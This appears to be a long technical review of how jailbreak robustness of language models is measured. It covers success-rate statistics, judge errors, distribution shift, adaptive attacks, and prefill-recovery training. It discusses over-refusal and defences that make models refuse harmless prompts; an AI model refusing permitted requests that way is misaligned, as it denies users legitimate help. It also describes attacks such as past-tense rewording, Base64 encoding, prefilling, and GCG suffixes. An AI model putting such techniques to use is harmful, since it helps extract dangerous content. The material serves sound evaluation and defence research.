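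Earlier studies described the growth in success as a power law. For the failure rate, this would mean that each doubling of N cuts the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. Biroli finds that the factor slowly increases, so a power law fitted to a few attempts would underestimate what a persistent attacker can do. Some researchers have also reported that failures eventually fall exponentially, which Biroli attributes to the limited size of the request sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once it is the only one left, the expected failure rate depends on that request alone.

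He fitted the model to results from up to 100 variations and used it to predict success at 10,000. The predictions held with two automated judges and on requests left out of the fit. However, the tests covered language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most tests added noise to the vectors that represent the input, which requires white-box access. The fitted model also doesn't apply to attacks that build on earlier attempts, such as GCG or PAIR.

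Attempts may also depend on each other because they share something. Suppose that 5% of variations have a 40% chance of working and the others never work, which again averages 2%. An attacker who samples one answer from each of 100 variations succeeds 87% of the time. With ten answers from each of ten variations, the attacker still gets 100 answers but succeeds only 40% of the time, because most of the repeated samples go to variations that can't work. Biroli's general formula covers both choices, with N variations and M answers from each:

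ASR(N, M) = average over r of 1 − [average over a of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ

He finds that taking several answers per variation can still save compute. In this model, using new variations is never worse for a fixed total number of answers, so the saving has to come from repeated answers taking less compute than answers to new variations.

Every attempt to jailbreak a request may fail by chance, even if the attack can succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts will all fail 37% of the time. Biroli's fit therefore treats unbroken requests as having a success rate too low to measure, rather than zero.

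### Baselines with the same number of attempts

Success rises with the number of attempts, so comparing an attack with no attack is fair only if both get the same number. Struppek and colleagues matched the number for the pooled score by running a control with 115 attempts per request and no prefill.

They also built a comparable baseline for the best-strategy score. They split the 115 plain answers into 23 groups of five, treated each group as a strategy, and reported the highest success rate among the groups. The groups differ only by chance, but choosing the highest of 23 scores inflates the result. If each of 179 requests had a 10% chance of success within five attempts, the best of 23 identical groups would typically score about 14%. Choosing the best strategy inflates its score in the same way, so a baseline without this selection would make that strategy look better than it is.

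Even a matched comparison can hide an effect when the scores are close to 100%. Suppose an attack doubles the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 4%. With five independent attempts, the success rate rises from 9.6% to 18.5%. With 115, it rises from 90% to 99%, which looks like a small gain. Reporting success rates for several numbers of attempts avoids this problem and shows roughly how many ordinary attempts match one attempt with the attack.

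Attack success rates are also subject to random variation. For a score of 75% on 179 requests, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, if the requests are a random sample of the ones that matter. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Judges and thresholds

The simplest judge searches for stock refusal phrases. It is fast and reproducible, but it counts gibberish, evasions and changes of subject as harmful.

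Trained classifiers, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, read the request and the answer and label the answer safe or unsafe. They can recognise a harmless answer even if it contains no refusal phrase. But a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a vague paragraph from working instructions.

Graded rubrics try to measure that difference. StrongREJECT is a set of 313 harmful requests that comes with one. A language model decides whether the answer refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

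score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. The rubric doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so a detailed, confident answer can score well even if it is made up.

An evaluator can average these scores or choose a threshold that an answer must reach to count as a success. The answer in the example is a success at a threshold of 0.5 and a failure at 0.8. Struppek and colleagues used 0.8. Their main judge rated helpfulness to an attacker from 0 to 5, so only a 4 or a 5 counted.

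The score threshold for success can change which attack looks stronger. In Ha and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, conversations and compressed single prompts did about equally well at a threshold of 0.25, but conversations were clearly ahead when only perfect scores counted as successes.

### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two types of error. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the true ASR for single attempts is p, the measured rate is

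q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of successful attacks (s = 90%) and wrongly labels 5% of failed attacks as successes (f = 5%). If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate is 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 5.9%, and most of the attacks counted as successes actually failed. False positives therefore matter most for the safest models.

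The judge's errors also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently each time. After 115 attempts per request, the pooled ASR would be 69%. Running the same judge on a matched baseline would expose much of this error, but perhaps not all of it, because a plain refusal is easier to judge than a half-compliant answer to an attack.

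If an evaluator knows s and f, the formula gives the true rate as p = (q − f) / (s − f). But s and f depend on the answers as well as the judge. A judge that people have checked on ordinary refusals and clear instructions may do much worse on the answers that a new attack produces. In *MultiBreak*, for example, Llama Guard flagged 60% of the answers that people considered harmless. At that rate, a set of entirely harmless answers would get an ASR of about 60%.

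Wording alone can change a judge's verdict, as Gong and colleagues found when they rewrote answers. Some attacks alter the wording of answers in unusual ways, such as scrambling the text. Struppek and colleagues automatically cleaned up such answers before judging them, and the few errors they found by hand did not seem to affect the overall trends.

Requiring several judges to agree can reduce false positives, but it can also cause them to miss more harmful answers. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals. A panel of five language models re-examined every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful. If each judge wrongly flagged 20% of harmless answers, independently of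 the others, the panel would wrongly flag only 0.7%. If each independently caught 80% of harmful answers, the panel would catch only 74%.

Real judges are likely to share some mistakes, so the reduction in false positives is probably smaller. Re-examining only apparent successes also can't recover a harmful answer that the original judge missed. The final score is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. This makes the method reasonable for confirming that a weakness exists, but less suitable for showing that a model is safe.

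### The cost of refusing

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, and so does a model that produces only gibberish. Evaluations should therefore report ASR alongside the rate of over-refusal (refusals of harmless requests) and some test of general ability.

XSTest is a common test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model could pass the safe ones by answering everything.

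Even a low over-refusal rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. For example, a defence might cut ASR from 40% to 10% but refuse 8% of harmless requests. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are jailbreak attempts, the defence prevents 30 harmful answers and refuses 7,992 harmless requests. This could still be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons, but probably not for mild profanity. XSTest doesn't measure how often a model would refuse ordinary users, because its prompts are deliberately confusing.

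An attack that damages a model's general ability may produce harmful answers of little use. Struppek and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and science questions with and without a prefill. On Qwen3-Next, most strategies reduced accuracy little or not at all, and those that reduced it more tended to have low ASRs. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the science questions fell by an average of 14.8 points when the prefill bypassed its reasoning.

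### What the companies report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two jailbreak tests, both run with production safeguards, such as separate classifiers, switched off. The tests therefore measure the model's own refusals, not the whole product's resistance to jailbreaks.

One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacking models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks that Astra refuses, with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. OpenAI points out that older models score badly partly because the attackers designed the prompts to beat them. The gap between Astra and its predecessors is therefore a poor estimate of how much safer Astra is against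 an attacker who targets it.

The other test uses attackers that hold a conversation and adapt to the model's answers. OpenAI held these attackers out of training and says they differ considerably from those it used in training. The score is the share of cases in which the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. This equals 1 − ASR_any for a pool of n attempts, so unlike a single average, it shows how resistance declines as the attacker makes more attempts.

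For prompt injection, the same card reports an average per query. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for the earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 88%. Differences in difficulty would probably make the real figure lower, but the example shows how much an attack success rate can depend on the number of attempts allowed.

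In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every non-refusal counts as a successful attack, their ASRs are 8.5% and 41%. The card also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improved on both. The sections on jailbreaks don't give the grader's error rate or describe a prefilling test.

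Grader errors can affect these results. In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the faster version of the model scored lower than its predecessor on an adapted StrongREJECT, and it attributed some of the errors to the grader. OpenAI had also removed the examples that all its models, including older ones, handled safely. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but the scores are not comparable with results on the full set.

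A newer model isn't always more resistant to jailbreaks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the company adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Over-refusal results are especially important after such a change, because moving the boundary can lower ASR just by making the model refuse more.

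A result also has to state which safeguards were on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several configurations of the same model. With the separate biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, but every version with full production safeguards refused them. Testing only with full safeguards would have missed the weakness in the model. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The test is weaker evidence about the new version, because OpenAI knew about the failure when it made the change.

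Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports separate evaluations of harmful and benign requests, a harder version of each, and multi-turn tests. Anthropic added several of its new safeguard tests because models were nearing the maximum score on the old ones.

The September 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show why one number isn't enough. According to Anthropic, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests it did about as well as Mythos 5. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved the results, so customers who use the model without them may see different behaviour. Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes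 the two as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable.

Anthropic, which has been drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with outside partners, also reports that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. An ASR leaves out severity, which is useful to know because one method that unlocks serious cyberattacks may matter more than hundreds of minor failures. But finding no critical jailbreak is only informative if readers know how hard people searched. If none of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

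These differences make it hard to rank the companies' models. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single safety protocol that covers several types of risk and that developers apply consistently to leading models. Comparing one company's refusal rate without safeguards with another's search for critical jailbreaks with safeguards on would not show which model is safer, even if both results are accurate.

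## What "in distribution" and "out of distribution" mean for jailbreak tests

Whether an attack success rate (ASR) carries over to other tests depends partly on how the test cases relate to the cases the developers trained on.

In statistics, a distribution is a source of cases and the probability of drawing each one. A test is in distribution if its cases come from the same source as the training cases, and out of distribution if they come from a different one. The usual way to test in distribution is to set aside a random part of a dataset, train the model on the rest and test it on the part set aside. The score estimates how the model would do on new cases from that source, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of test cases grows.

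A held-out test does not estimate how often attacks from another source would succeed. Suppose that 2% of the attacks in the test succeed against a defence, but 80% succeed when they are of a type missing from the dataset. If attackers use the missing type a tenth of the time, the real success rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% = 9.8%. If they always use it, the rate is 80%. A larger held-out test would only measure the 2% more precisely.

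### Five ways to depart from training

A jailbreak test case combines a harmful request with a way of attacking. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat these as separate dimensions, since any attack can go with any request. But there is more than one way to change the attack. Take a defence that developers trained on short harmful prefills for AdvBench requests. A test could change:

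- the request set, by using similar prefills with ClearHarm requests
- the variant of the attack, by using longer prefills or a different format
- the attack family, by using GCG suffixes or Crescendo conversations
- the position of the attack, by putting the harmful text in the middle of a refusal, as Lyu and colleagues did
- the language or phrasing, by translating the request or changing its tense

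These changes overlap, and they can be large or small. A new request set may closely resemble the old one. For example, a random split of AdvBench is a weak test of new requests because the set has so many near-duplicates that similar requests will end up on both sides.

Some tests change both the requests and the attack family. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, present DOOR, which combines harmful-opening training with a penalty on harmful answers. Their training requests came from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. For the multi-turn test they kept to SORRY-Bench and changed the attack family. For the suffix tests they changed both, taking the requests from HarmBench. If a defence did badly on the suffix tests, that result alone would not show which change was responsible. Testing old and new requests with both old and new attacks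 would separate the two effects.

An attacker can also create an unfamiliar case by combining familiar attacks. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found this in a small test on GPT-OSS-20B, reported in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*.

### Three uses of the same words

Zhao and colleagues call HarmBench out of distribution, so for them the term refers to the request set.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) applies the terms to the attack strategy. Its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well a defence adapts to six attack strategies from a few examples of each. In-distribution tests use the same strategies as the examples, and out-of-distribution tests use new variants of them, such as switching to Morse code in an attack that encodes the request. The training set and the two test sets each use 100 AdvBench requests with no overlap, so even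 the in-distribution test has new requests.

Some of the six variants change the original attack much more than others. The many-shot jailbreaking variant only adds more examples to the prompt, while the Crescendo variant encodes every user message, which changes the text completely. An average over all six therefore mixes small changes with large ones.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) call past-tense rewording and translation "in-distribution exploits" because the resulting requests are ordinary language. They also place these requests outside the training distribution. The two statements are compatible because the requests fall within the distribution of natural text as a whole but outside that of the examples used in safety training.

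The table applies each use of the terms to four test cases, sometimes extending it further than the researchers did. It assumes a defence developed using role-play and cipher attacks on one set of requests.

| Test case | Label refers to request set | Label refers to attack variant | Label refers to natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar role-play attack, new request set | Out | In | In |
| Familiar requests, cipher attack with a new encoding | In | Out | Probably out |
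| Familiar requests in the past tense | In | Neither | In |
| Familiar requests with a GCG suffix | In | Neither | Out |

"Neither" appears because both of Peng and colleagues' labels require a strategy the defence has already seen. No case gets the same label in all three columns. A claim that a defence "generalises out of distribution" therefore means little unless the researchers state what was new.

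### Robust risk

Hu and colleagues use a standard formula from adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Let L(x) be a loss that is high when the model answers prompt x harmfully, and let Δ be the set of changes that an attacker may make to the prompt. The robust loss is the worst result that any allowed change can produce:

ℓ(x) = max L(x + δ), over all δ in Δ

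In their method, δ is a change to the vectors that represent the tokens, so x + δ need not correspond to any real text. The population robust risk is the average of ℓ over the true distribution of prompts, q. The empirical robust risk is the average over the n prompts in a dataset:

R_pop = average of ℓ(x) over x drawn from q

R_emp = (1/n) × Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ)

If L is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, R_emp is the share of prompts in the dataset for which a perfect attacker could get a harmful answer.

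Developers want R_pop to be low, but training can only work on the dataset, and no real search always finds the worst change. Write R_found for the risk that the actual search finds. The shortfall then has two parts:

R_pop − R_found = (R_pop − R_emp) + (R_emp − R_found)

Suppose a search breaks 5% of the prompts in a dataset, a perfect search would break 20%, and a perfect search over all natural prompts would break 45%. A better optimiser could recover at most 15 points of the 40-point shortfall, because the other 25 come from prompts that the dataset doesn't represent. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work focused on the search and neglected coverage, which is why a model can resist an optimised suffix and still answer a reworded request.

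They propose training on prompts from a generator that imitates natural text. They prove that the two risks then differ by at most 2Mε, where M is an upper bound on the absolute value of the loss, and ε is the average total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1) between the generator's distribution of prompts for a given response and the true one. A closer imitation of q therefore lowers the bound. But q is unknown for real language, so nobody can calculate ε or use the theorem to certify a particular defence.

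#### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues also divide prompts by why they work. A data-specific prompt, such as a past-tense request, tends to come before harmful text in the underlying data. It should work on many models because most learn from similar data. A model-specific prompt exploits a peculiarity of one model, so harmful text is likely to follow it in that model's output but unlikely to follow it in the underlying data. Most GCG suffixes are model-specific.

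In practice, researchers have to judge this by testing whether a prompt transfers to other models. Hu and colleagues made attacks on Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models. The prompts from their generator transferred much better than GCG suffixes or Best-of-N variations. But the method used to produce a prompt doesn't determine its type, since some GCG suffixes also work on several models, as Zou and colleagues found with GPT-3.5.

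Training against weaknesses specific to one model may not fix the weaknesses it shares with other models, and testing with a fixed set of suffixes from another model may miss weaknesses specific to the model under test.

### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a very simple rewording. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests into a question about how people did the same thing in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced a harmful answer. The figures are the percentages of requests for which the attack succeeded, as judged by GPT-4 except where stated.

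| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama-3-70B as judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |

Repeated attempts explain only part of this, since a single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG, but that training did not protect it from a change of tense, although the model was also fairly weak against direct requests.

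A question about the past can be more innocent than the original request, so the scores may overstate how harmful some answers are. The gap between the two judges supports this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that o1 models often gave general information that would be less useful to an attacker. The attack worked best on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where they suspect that conspicuous words make the harmful request easier to recognize.

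They attribute the failures to a lack of past-tense examples in refusal training, and tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the ASR fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal on harmless but borderline requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the ASR fell to zero and over-refusal rose to 22%.

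The result fits their explanation, but the ASR fell to zero partly because the model refused more of everything. The 2% mix is better evidence, because the ASR fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three points. After this training, the test's past-tense phrasing was in distribution, and the model passed the test on requests it had not seen.

It is less clear why refusal should carry over between some phrasings and not others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work in which safety training in English also worked in other languages. They suggest that models represent a sentence and its translation similarly but have to represent different tenses differently. They did not test this explanation, and Hu and colleagues cite translation into less common languages as another way around refusal.

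### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had already given a general explanation for such failures in *Jailbroken*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow requests in forms where it has never learned to refuse. They call this "mismatched generalisation". The input is out of distribution for safety training but within the scope of pretraining.

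Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read requests in Base64, presumably because web text contains a lot of it, and answered some that they refused in plain English. The 32 requests in the smaller test came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, which had informed the models' safety training. New attacks based on Wei and colleagues' ideas succeeded on all 32. The models were probably familiar with requests like these, so the attacks were new mainly in form.

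Mismatched generalisation occurs only when a model understands the unfamiliar form of a request. A weak model may answer an encoded request harmlessly because it can't decode it, while a stronger model may do worse on the same test. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that making models larger will not fix the problem, and could make it worse, unless safety training expands along with the model's abilities. Failure to decode also makes low attack success rates harder to interpret. In the MLCommons tests, encoding attacks got unsafe answers much less often than role-play attacks, and Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to decode the prompts. Sending those models harmless requests in the same encoding would show whether they can decode it.

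Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, separate forms that safety training omits from forms that it covers with too few examples. They reserve the term "mismatched generalisation" for the omitted forms and call the other problem a lack of robustness. Telling the two apart would require the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

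Wei and colleagues' other explanation is competing objectives, where following instructions or continuing a text conflicts with refusing. One of their attacks tells the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, which is much like prefilling but done through the user's message. The past-tense attack contains no such instruction, so it is a clearer example of mismatched generalisation.

### From a good score to robustness

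Developers may be tempted to argue that a defence is robust because it passes in-distribution tests. That argument depends on several assumptions.

It assumes that the score is accurate for the source it came from. That assumption can be reasonable with a reliable judge, enough attempts and a random split. But people choose or write the requests in most sets by hand, so even a well-measured score describes the set better than it describes harmful requests in general.

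It also assumes that future attacks will come from the same source. The past-tense results are a counterexample. GPT-4o refused 99 of the 100 requests in their original form, but at least one rewording worked for 88 of them.

Even if the source stayed the same, attackers could often succeed against a model with a low average failure rate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. That failure rate may be low enough when failures happen only by accident, but an attacker searches for the failure on purpose and can reuse it.

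Finally, the argument assumes that attackers won't change their methods in response to the defence. Real attackers have every reason to.

A failed test supports a much stronger conclusion than a passed one. If known attacks within the threat model often succeed, the defence is not robust, however well it does on other tests. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat resistance to existing attacks as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

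### Adaptive attackers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. The paper is about image classifiers, but the definition applies equally well to language models.

Wei and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for an attacker who chooses the next prompt after reading the model's answers. PAIR and Crescendo are adaptive in this sense. But someone who runs either with its standard settings has not tailored the attack to a particular defence, so the test may not meet Athalye and colleagues' definition.

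It's tempting to think of an adaptive attack as a test that is very far out of distribution. But a distribution stays the same when the defence changes, and an adaptive attacker does not. Let S(x, D) be 1 if test case x succeeds against defence D and 0 otherwise. A fixed test with cases x₁, …, xₙ measures

ASR_fixed(D) = (1/n) × Σᵢ S(xᵢ, D)

An adaptive attacker chooses a method a from the set A of everything the threat model allows, and applies it to requests r₁, …, rₙ:

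ASR_adaptive(D) = max over a in A of (1/n) × Σᵢ S(a(rᵢ), D)

If developers train on every case in the fixed test, ASR_fixed may drop to zero, but ASR_adaptive may hardly change because the attacker can choose a different a. For the same reason, Athalye and colleagues say that if developers modify a defence after an evaluation, the adaptive attack must account for the new version.

An adaptive attack can use ordinary prompts. If a defence handles most role-play prompts but misses a few, the attacker can search for those few, and each would be in distribution. Even a very strange prompt is not adaptive if someone wrote it before the defence existed. The unseen variants in RapidResponseBench are meant to imitate attackers who modify their methods, but they don't change in response to each defence, so they test one part of adaptation.

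No evaluator can calculate the maximum over A, because A contains too many methods. A real adaptive test gives only a lower bound on that maximum, and the bound depends on the attacker's effort and skill. Nasr and colleagues therefore object to evaluations that reuse old prompts, which worked on earlier models but were not designed against the new defence.

### Unknown training data

These labels depend on how a test compares with the training data, and companies rarely publish the data they use for refusal training, so an outside researcher can't establish that a test is out of distribution for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The developer can establish this at least in part. For example, OpenAI reported testing GPT-6 Astra with attackers it had held out of training.

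Open-weight models have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues used DOOR to train versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B that had already received safety training from their developers. The DOOR training data didn't include HarmBench requests, but outsiders don't know whether similar requests appeared in the earlier training. Comparing each model before and after DOOR measures what DOOR added, because both versions share the earlier training. It can't show how the model would treat requests that it had never encountered at any stage.

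The same request set can also be in distribution for one defence and out of distribution for another. Zhao and colleagues use HarmBench as an out-of-distribution test, while Hu and colleagues train on it and test on JailbreakBench. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes another defence whose training data come from HarmBench, with ClearHarm among the tests. If two defences have similar HarmBench scores, one may therefore have been tested in distribution and the other out of distribution.

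### Published attacks get old

Once an attack is public, developers can train against it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested published GCG suffixes, which other researchers had optimised on Vicuna, and found that they worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. With the same judge, rewording requests in the past tense worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore looked much safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo under the older attack but less safe under the newer one.

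Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that developers patch known attacks. Another possible explanation is that suffixes from Vicuna work better on GPT-3.5 because of how Vicuna was trained.

Some published attacks become training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses role-play attacks for training from the in-distribution set that Peng and colleagues released. That set can no longer test how a model trained this way handles unfamiliar attacks.

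In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of newer models' better scores could be explained by exposure to HarmBench. They fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench and tested 13 attacks. The average attack success rate fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on new requests that overlapped little with it. The fine-tuned models still averaged 32.1% on HarmBench, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues conclude that recent gains come mainly from better safety training rather than exposure to the benchmark.

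The evidence for this is weak. The paper compares the fine-tuned models with two of the safest newer ones, although it reports attack success rates as high as 63% for two others, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. One of the "older" models, Qwen2.5-7B, came out after HarmBench. For all 13 attacks, the published results for fine-tuned Qwen on the new requests are identical to those for fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench. This looks like a copying error, so the similar drops are not reliable evidence that the training carried over to new requests.

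Attacks stay useful as tests for longer if they are kept secret. Maple and colleagues do not disclose which attacks they used, partly so that developers can't tune their models to the benchmark. However, this also means outsiders can't check how the attacks differ from public ones. The techniques were already known, so models may have learned to recognise their general form.

That might explain why Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, even though the overall rate across eight open-weight models rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these three models may have recognised the jailbreak, failed to understand the altered request, or given answers that the judge could not decode. Their results can't separate these explanations. Putting harmless requests into the same attack formats would help, because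 a model that has only learned to recognise the format would refuse those too.

Past-tense rewording has been public since July 2024. If a model from late 2026 resists it, the developers may have improved refusal in general or may just have trained it on past-tense examples, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did. To tell these apart, a tester would need a rewording that nobody had published when the model was trained.

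## Does training against prefilling protect against other attacks?

If refusal is shallow because the training data contain no examples of a model recovering from a harmful opening, an obvious remedy is to add some, as harmful-opening training does. This should make prefilling attacks succeed less often, since a prefilling test measures almost exactly the ability to recover. It is less obvious that the training should also help against suffix or multi-turn attacks.

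Standard refusal fine-tuning can leave models vulnerable to prefilling. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), it reduced average attack success rates to about 6% on Gemma-2-2B and 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but with an affirmative prefill, the same models gave harmful answers 65% and 43% of the time.

### Harmful-opening training

Qi and colleagues built each training example from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. Their loss is

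L = −α × average of log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − (1 − α) × average of log P(y | z)

where z is a harmless request and y is the original model's answer to it. The first term makes a refusal more likely after a harmful opening. The harmful tokens are only context, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The second term keeps the model's ordinary answers roughly as they were. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They used k = 0, which is normal refusal training, half the time, and otherwise chose k at random between 1 and 100.

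They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in their tests. The table gives ASRs in percent. "Varied sampling" means generating answers at many randomness settings. MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests.

| Attack | Request set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
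| GCG suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

All three attacks were tested on the same HEx-PHI requests, so we can compare them directly. Training against prefilling removed 93% of the successes with 5-token prefills, 79% with varied sampling and 50% with GCG. The requests were new to the model in every case. The prefills were in distribution in attack family and length, while the GCG suffixes belonged to a family the training did not include.

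Training against prefilling partly protects against GCG. The protection may be incomplete because a suffix stays in the context after the answer begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many suffixes affect how a model continues as well as how it starts, and no training example contained a suffix. Before training, GCG was much more successful on AdvBench than on HEx-PHI, but afterwards it was about equally successful on both, so the estimated benefit depends on which request set the evaluator uses.

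The training barely affected the quality of ordinary answers. The share that a judge preferred to an older OpenAI model's answers fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues warn that future adaptive attacks may still defeat the method.

### The same recipe on other models

In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe and settings on Llama-3-8B as one component of a larger defence. Tested alone, this component cut ASR for 10-token prefills from 81.5% to 0.6%. GCG success fell from 7% to zero, but this is weak evidence because GCG rarely succeeded before the training. DeepInception, an attack that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes, fell from 23.0% to 6.6%. Again, the training helped against other attacks, but less completely than against prefills.

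Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran a more demanding test on five models by optimising GCG and PAIR directly against each trained model, so the attacks could adjust to the defence. They also used FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of the request and tells the model how to recover it. The table shows percentages before and after harmful-opening training. The last column is the share of 50 harmless but alarming-looking XSTest prompts that the model answered.

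| Model | GCG | PAIR | FlipAttack | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0 → 3.5 | 11.0 → 9.0 | 10.0 → 0 | 72 → 30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.5 → 8.5 | 18.5 → 4.5 | 23.0 → 0 | 98 → 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.5 → 8.0 | 31.0 → 5.5 | 21.0 → 0.5 | 98 → 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.0 → 23.5 | 32.0 → 31.5 | 82.0 → 82.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.0 → 43.0 | 27.0 → 10.0 | 61.0 → 0 | 94 → 98 |

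GCG's success rate fell below 10% on three models, but those three also began refusing most of the harmless XSTest prompts. The two models that kept answering them remained fairly vulnerable to GCG. Some of the apparent protection against suffixes may therefore be a general reluctance to answer anything that looks dangerous. That reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen became much more resistant to PAIR and FlipAttack without refusing more harmless prompts. All five models still answered at least 95% of everyday requests.

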